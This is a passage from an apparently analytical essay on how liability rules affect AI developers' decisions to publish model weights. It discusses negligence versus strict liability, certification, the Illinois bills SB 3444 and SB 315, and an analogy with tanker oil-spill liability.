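
The university's case illustrates Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, which is that developers pay for all the harm their models do but keep only part of the benefit. A's $8m does not include the benefits to others. Researchers who want to study how a model works inside usually need the weights. Small companies gain from not depending on a few large laboratories, and a country whose models spread widely may have more influence over how others use AI.

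Suppose publishing A's model would bring other people benefits worth $12m, and selling access would bring them $3m. After adding A's own gains and subtracting expected harm of $10m and $2m, publishing is worth $10m to society and selling access $6m. The joint rule with no time limit would lead A to sell access, at a loss to society of $4m. But if publishing brought other people only $6m, it would be worth $4m to society, and A ought to sell access. Under several liability, A would publish anyway. The same rule can be too harsh for one model and too lenient for another, and a court or legislature would rarely have the figures to tell which.

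Ramakrishnan describes a developer that gives a copy of its weights to a university, which fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay for a wrong diagnosis caused by the university's carelessness, unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. A rule that made the developer pay anyway would discourage it from sharing the weights at all. Insurance might not solve the problem, because nobody can list in advance all the uses of a general-purpose model. In 2012, California's Supreme Court refused to hold makers of non-defective components liable for harm from the finished products that others built around them, partly because it doubted they could insure against every such product.

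He also cites vaccines, where fear of lawsuits probably drove useful products off the market until Congress limited manufacturers' liability. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Congress set up a programme at the same time to compensate people injured by vaccines. A developer that asks only for limited liability is leaving out the compensation.

Supporters of strict liability, including Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, answer that the government can subsidise an activity whose benefits its owner cannot charge for, and still make the owner pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this would rarely work, because a general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular capabilities, and officials would struggle to design one for each. His argument is strongest for the thousands of small choices about what a model will answer. But publishing the weights is a single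 decision, so a grant could target it. In the example, any grant above $1.8m would be enough for A to publish under the joint rule with no time limit. Officials would still have to distinguish the model worth $12m to other people from the one worth $6m.

The value of an open release may also change over time. Ramakrishnan expects powerful hacking models to become common, after which publishing another may help defenders more than attackers, though he regards this as an unsettled empirical question. The wave of attacks in the autumn of 2026 shows that attackers use open models, but gives little indication of how many more attacks there would have been if defenders had not also had them.

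Even a negligence rule could deter developers from releasing weights, since juries make mistakes and even a successful defence costs money. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges dismiss weak cases early, sometimes by ruling that the developer owed no duty, but he does not want this to become a general immunity. Some people in the industry, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, think liability should apply only to products built for a particular customer's needs, never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan says the idea that developers owe nothing for foreseeable misuse is indefensible in law and in principle.

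### Safeguards that only a closed model can have

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Several bodies could compete on cost and method, so the government would not have to pick one standard while the technology was still changing quickly.

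Ball wants to encourage practices such as monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attempts to get round a model's safeguards. He acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor requests and can never guarantee that safeguards will hold. He leaves this problem unresolved, though in 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk.

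Ordinary negligence cases raise the same difficulty. A plaintiff's lawyer can always argue that the developer could have offered the same model through its own servers with stronger safeguards. If juries always accepted that argument, the law would in effect forbid open release without any legislature voting for it. Ramakrishnan's version of negligence avoids this by counting the benefits of openness in the developer's favour, but a developer cannot know before release how much weight a jury will give them. A cautious company may treat that uncertainty alone as a reason against release.

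Certification, which is meant to ease developers' fear of lawsuits, could make the imbalance worse. Suppose it removed all A's liability for a model on its own servers but was unavailable for published weights. Under the joint rule with the five-year limit, selling access would then be worth $5m to A and publishing $4.4m, so certification would have moved A away from publishing.

### Where users go when the weights are not published

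Gomes argues that restricting open models without providing a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere, as some people turn to unofficial copies and others to providers outside Western rules. The restrictions also make countries with little computing power more dependent on foreign cloud companies. By a count Gomes cites, only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered the specialised chips that AI needs. For a hospital in any other country, downloading a capable model may be the only practical way to run one on its own premises.

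The main evidence comes from American controls on chip exports. In 2025, US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160m worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months. This shows that people will evade a ban on something scarce and valuable. It is weaker evidence about liability, which bans nothing and acts on the developer instead of the user. If A stopped publishing because of lawsuits, some of its users would move to a foreign laboratory's weights and others would pay A for access. The whole argument depends on how many would do each, which nobody knows.

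Gomes favours controls built into the chips that run open models, and lists liability for companies that deploy modified models as one useful layer among several. The paper notes that liability influences commercial firms but does not affect non-commercial misuse. The examples of the start-up and the foreign laboratory suggest the same.

### What an exemption would cost

If the law exempted anyone who published weights from liability, A would keep the full $8m and publish in every case, including the one where society would be better off if A sold access instead. Under several liability, the hospital's victims would collect only C's $20m.

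An exemption would also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a $1m set of tests would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. Under several liability, the tests would save A $1.5m in expected damages, so A would run them. With an exemption, the tests would save A nothing. A careful rival that ran them would be $1m worse off than A and would get no legal credit for it. The Future of Life Institute's objection to contracts that shift liability onto smaller firms rests on similar reasoning.

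This reply is persuasive for companies that publish weights to sell something else. The university, however, may not release its model without an exemption. In that case, accident victims would give up a possible $30m in return for the benefits of the release. A more defensible rule would exempt only non-commercial developers that had run a stated set of tests, and use a fund or a levy on deployers to cover the exempt developers' share.

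Current law probably falls somewhere between the two positions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

### Subsidiaries, relocation and laboratories out of reach

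The rich firm in the table, A, could also put itself in the start-up's position by publishing the weights through a subsidiary. Under the joint rule with no time limit, A would otherwise sell access and keep $3.8m. If the subsidiary had $2m in assets, the group would risk only that $2m. Its expected damages would fall to $0.2m, and it would keep $7.8m before legal fees. The rule would then lead A to set up a shell company instead of keeping the weights private.

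The parent would remain liable for its own carelessness, so to shield the parent, the subsidiary would need its own staff and real control over the release. A large company could arrange this with some inconvenience, and the study of American factories after the *Bestfoods* ruling suggests that the group would then take less care. Courts could ignore the subsidiary under a clause like the one in SB 1047, but requiring proof of insurance before release would be simpler, because the group would need insurance whichever of its companies published the weights.

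Moving abroad to avoid liability is hard for a company that makes its money locally. Victims can usually still sue at home, so the developer escapes paying only if it leaves nothing behind for a court to seize. Developer A earns its $8m from cloud customers, so it would have to give up the income that made publishing worthwhile. A small group that publishes for reputation could move far more easily, but it may already have been judgment-proof.

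A developer might also stay put and keep its weights private, only for a foreign laboratory to publish an equivalent model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match the hacking ability of his company's newest model within 18 months. If an equivalent to A's model appeared after one year, A's restraint would avoid only the first year's risk from open weights, which at 1.2% a year is $1.2m of expected harm. Victims of later accidents would also have to claim against a laboratory they could not make pay, instead of against A.

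A year's delay can still be valuable when the danger is hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected parties, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Developers can also give trusted researchers the weights and everyone else an API, which would preserve some of the research benefit of openness with less risk. Liability might encourage such arrangements if courts treated them as evidence of care.

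### Illinois and the offer of a shield

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois bill SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability in return for published safety plans. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100m. It limits liability for "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn of property damage. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

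A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol describing its tests, its risk thresholds and its precautions, and followed the protocol before release.
- It published a report at release summarising the results.

Proving carelessness alone would therefore no longer be enough to win a case. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details from both documents. It could skip them if it expected no material difference in risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code for AI developers, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Nobody would have to approve the protocol, and the bill provides no insurance or fund for the people harmed.

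Open-weight developers would find the conditions especially easy to meet. A developer has to explain in its protocol how it will monitor for critical harm, but only "to the extent that the frontier model is deployed by the developer". A company that publishes weights and runs nothing itself would have little or no monitoring to explain.

The hospital accident is too small for the shield to apply, so A would still owe its $30m. If a similar failure did $2bn of damage, A might owe nothing. Ramakrishnan's example of the $5bn developer and the $200bn catastrophe shows the effect on precautions most clearly. Without a shield, the developer buys the basic safety regime, because spending $10m halves its risk of losing everything. With a shield, it could publish a modest protocol, follow it and skip the regime, unless a court was likely to call that reckless. Skipping the regime would double the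 expected harm to everyone else from $2bn to $4bn.

OpenAI testified for the bill. Its spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, which relays a WIRED report. The company also warned against a patchwork of state rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill and that one of its executives called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

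OpenAI changed its position within weeks. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported in May that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield. She said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on the shield for approval. This is a little hard to accept, since the shield was central to the bill, which its sponsor had described as an OpenAI initiative.

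BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill's last action as 22 May, when it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee without a vote of the full chamber. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), it requires large AI companies to write risk-reduction plans and have independent audits every year. Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. It doesn't shield developers from liability or give victims a new legal claim, but an auditor's report could help a victim show what a developer knew before it released a model.

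### The reasons developers have given

Chinese laboratories published many of the leading open models of 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy, and Gomes writes that it seemed to rival the best closed systems at a fraction of the cost. Alibaba followed with several generations of Qwen models, including the Qwen3.5 family in February 2026, which came with smaller versions and instructions for running them on ordinary computers. American companies also released open models, including Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 and, that August, OpenAI's first open-weight language models since 2019.

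Developers' stated reasons for releasing weights were mostly about competition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that giving work away earned respect and attracted talent, and that a closed model would not protect a lead for long. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the same year that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models and that he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's platform. Sam Altman said after DeepSeek released R1 that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

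Developers have cited safety when delaying or limiting releases. OpenAI delayed its open models in July 2025 for more tests, and Altman noted that the company could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI also fine-tuned a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Also in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly as its models grew more capable. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each cited the risk of cyberattacks as a reason for restricting access to some capabilities.

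None of these statements gave liability as a reason, but that is weak evidence that it didn't matter. A company worried about lawsuits has good reason not to say so, and its safety concerns may include the fear of being sued. Meta did openly blame the law in 2024, when it said it would withhold its models that handle images from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Llama 4's licence still denied rights to companies based there. The dispute was mainly about data protection, and users of products built on the models were unaffected. But Meta's decision shows that a large developer will change who gets its weights when it dislikes a legal risk. Such restrictions achieve little, because people in the EU can still obtain copies.

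### What happened when tankers became liable

Nobody has measured how a liability rule changes the number or quality of open releases. SB 1047 never became law, and the ARCH Act is only a model bill. Ordinary negligence law applied to all the American releases just described and did not prevent any of them, but hardly any victims had sued by then. The EU's directive may provide the first real test after 9 December 2026, because it treats commercial and non-commercial releases differently.

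Oil shipping is a more distant comparison, but its outcome is known. When Congress was debating unlimited liability for some spills in 1990, shipowners warned that they would abandon the American trade. Royal Dutch/Shell said it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports. The mutual clubs that insure most of the world's ships later refused to provide the payment guarantees that the new law required. People in the industry predicted that tankers would stop arriving when the requirement began to apply to them at the end of 1994.

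New specialist insurers appeared before the deadline and sold the guarantees, and the tankers kept coming. The United States imported considerably more crude oil at the end of the decade than at the beginning. The warnings may have been honest, since some owners did leave, but others replaced them because buyers would pay for the oil. A cloud company that publishes weights to win customers is in a similar position, but no customer will pay a university more to cover the extra risk.

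Shipowners had also long divided their fleets so that a separate company owned each ship. A victim who sued one of these companies might find that its only asset was the wreck. The 1990 law left this practice legal but required a guarantee for each ship, up to that ship's liability limit, so the owner's structure mattered much less to anyone claiming below the limit. Legislators could likewise require a guarantee for each published model, and A would then gain very little from using a thin subsidiary. But the Coast Guard enforces its rule by turning ships away from port, whereas hosting sites and deployers would again have to enforce a guarantee for weights.
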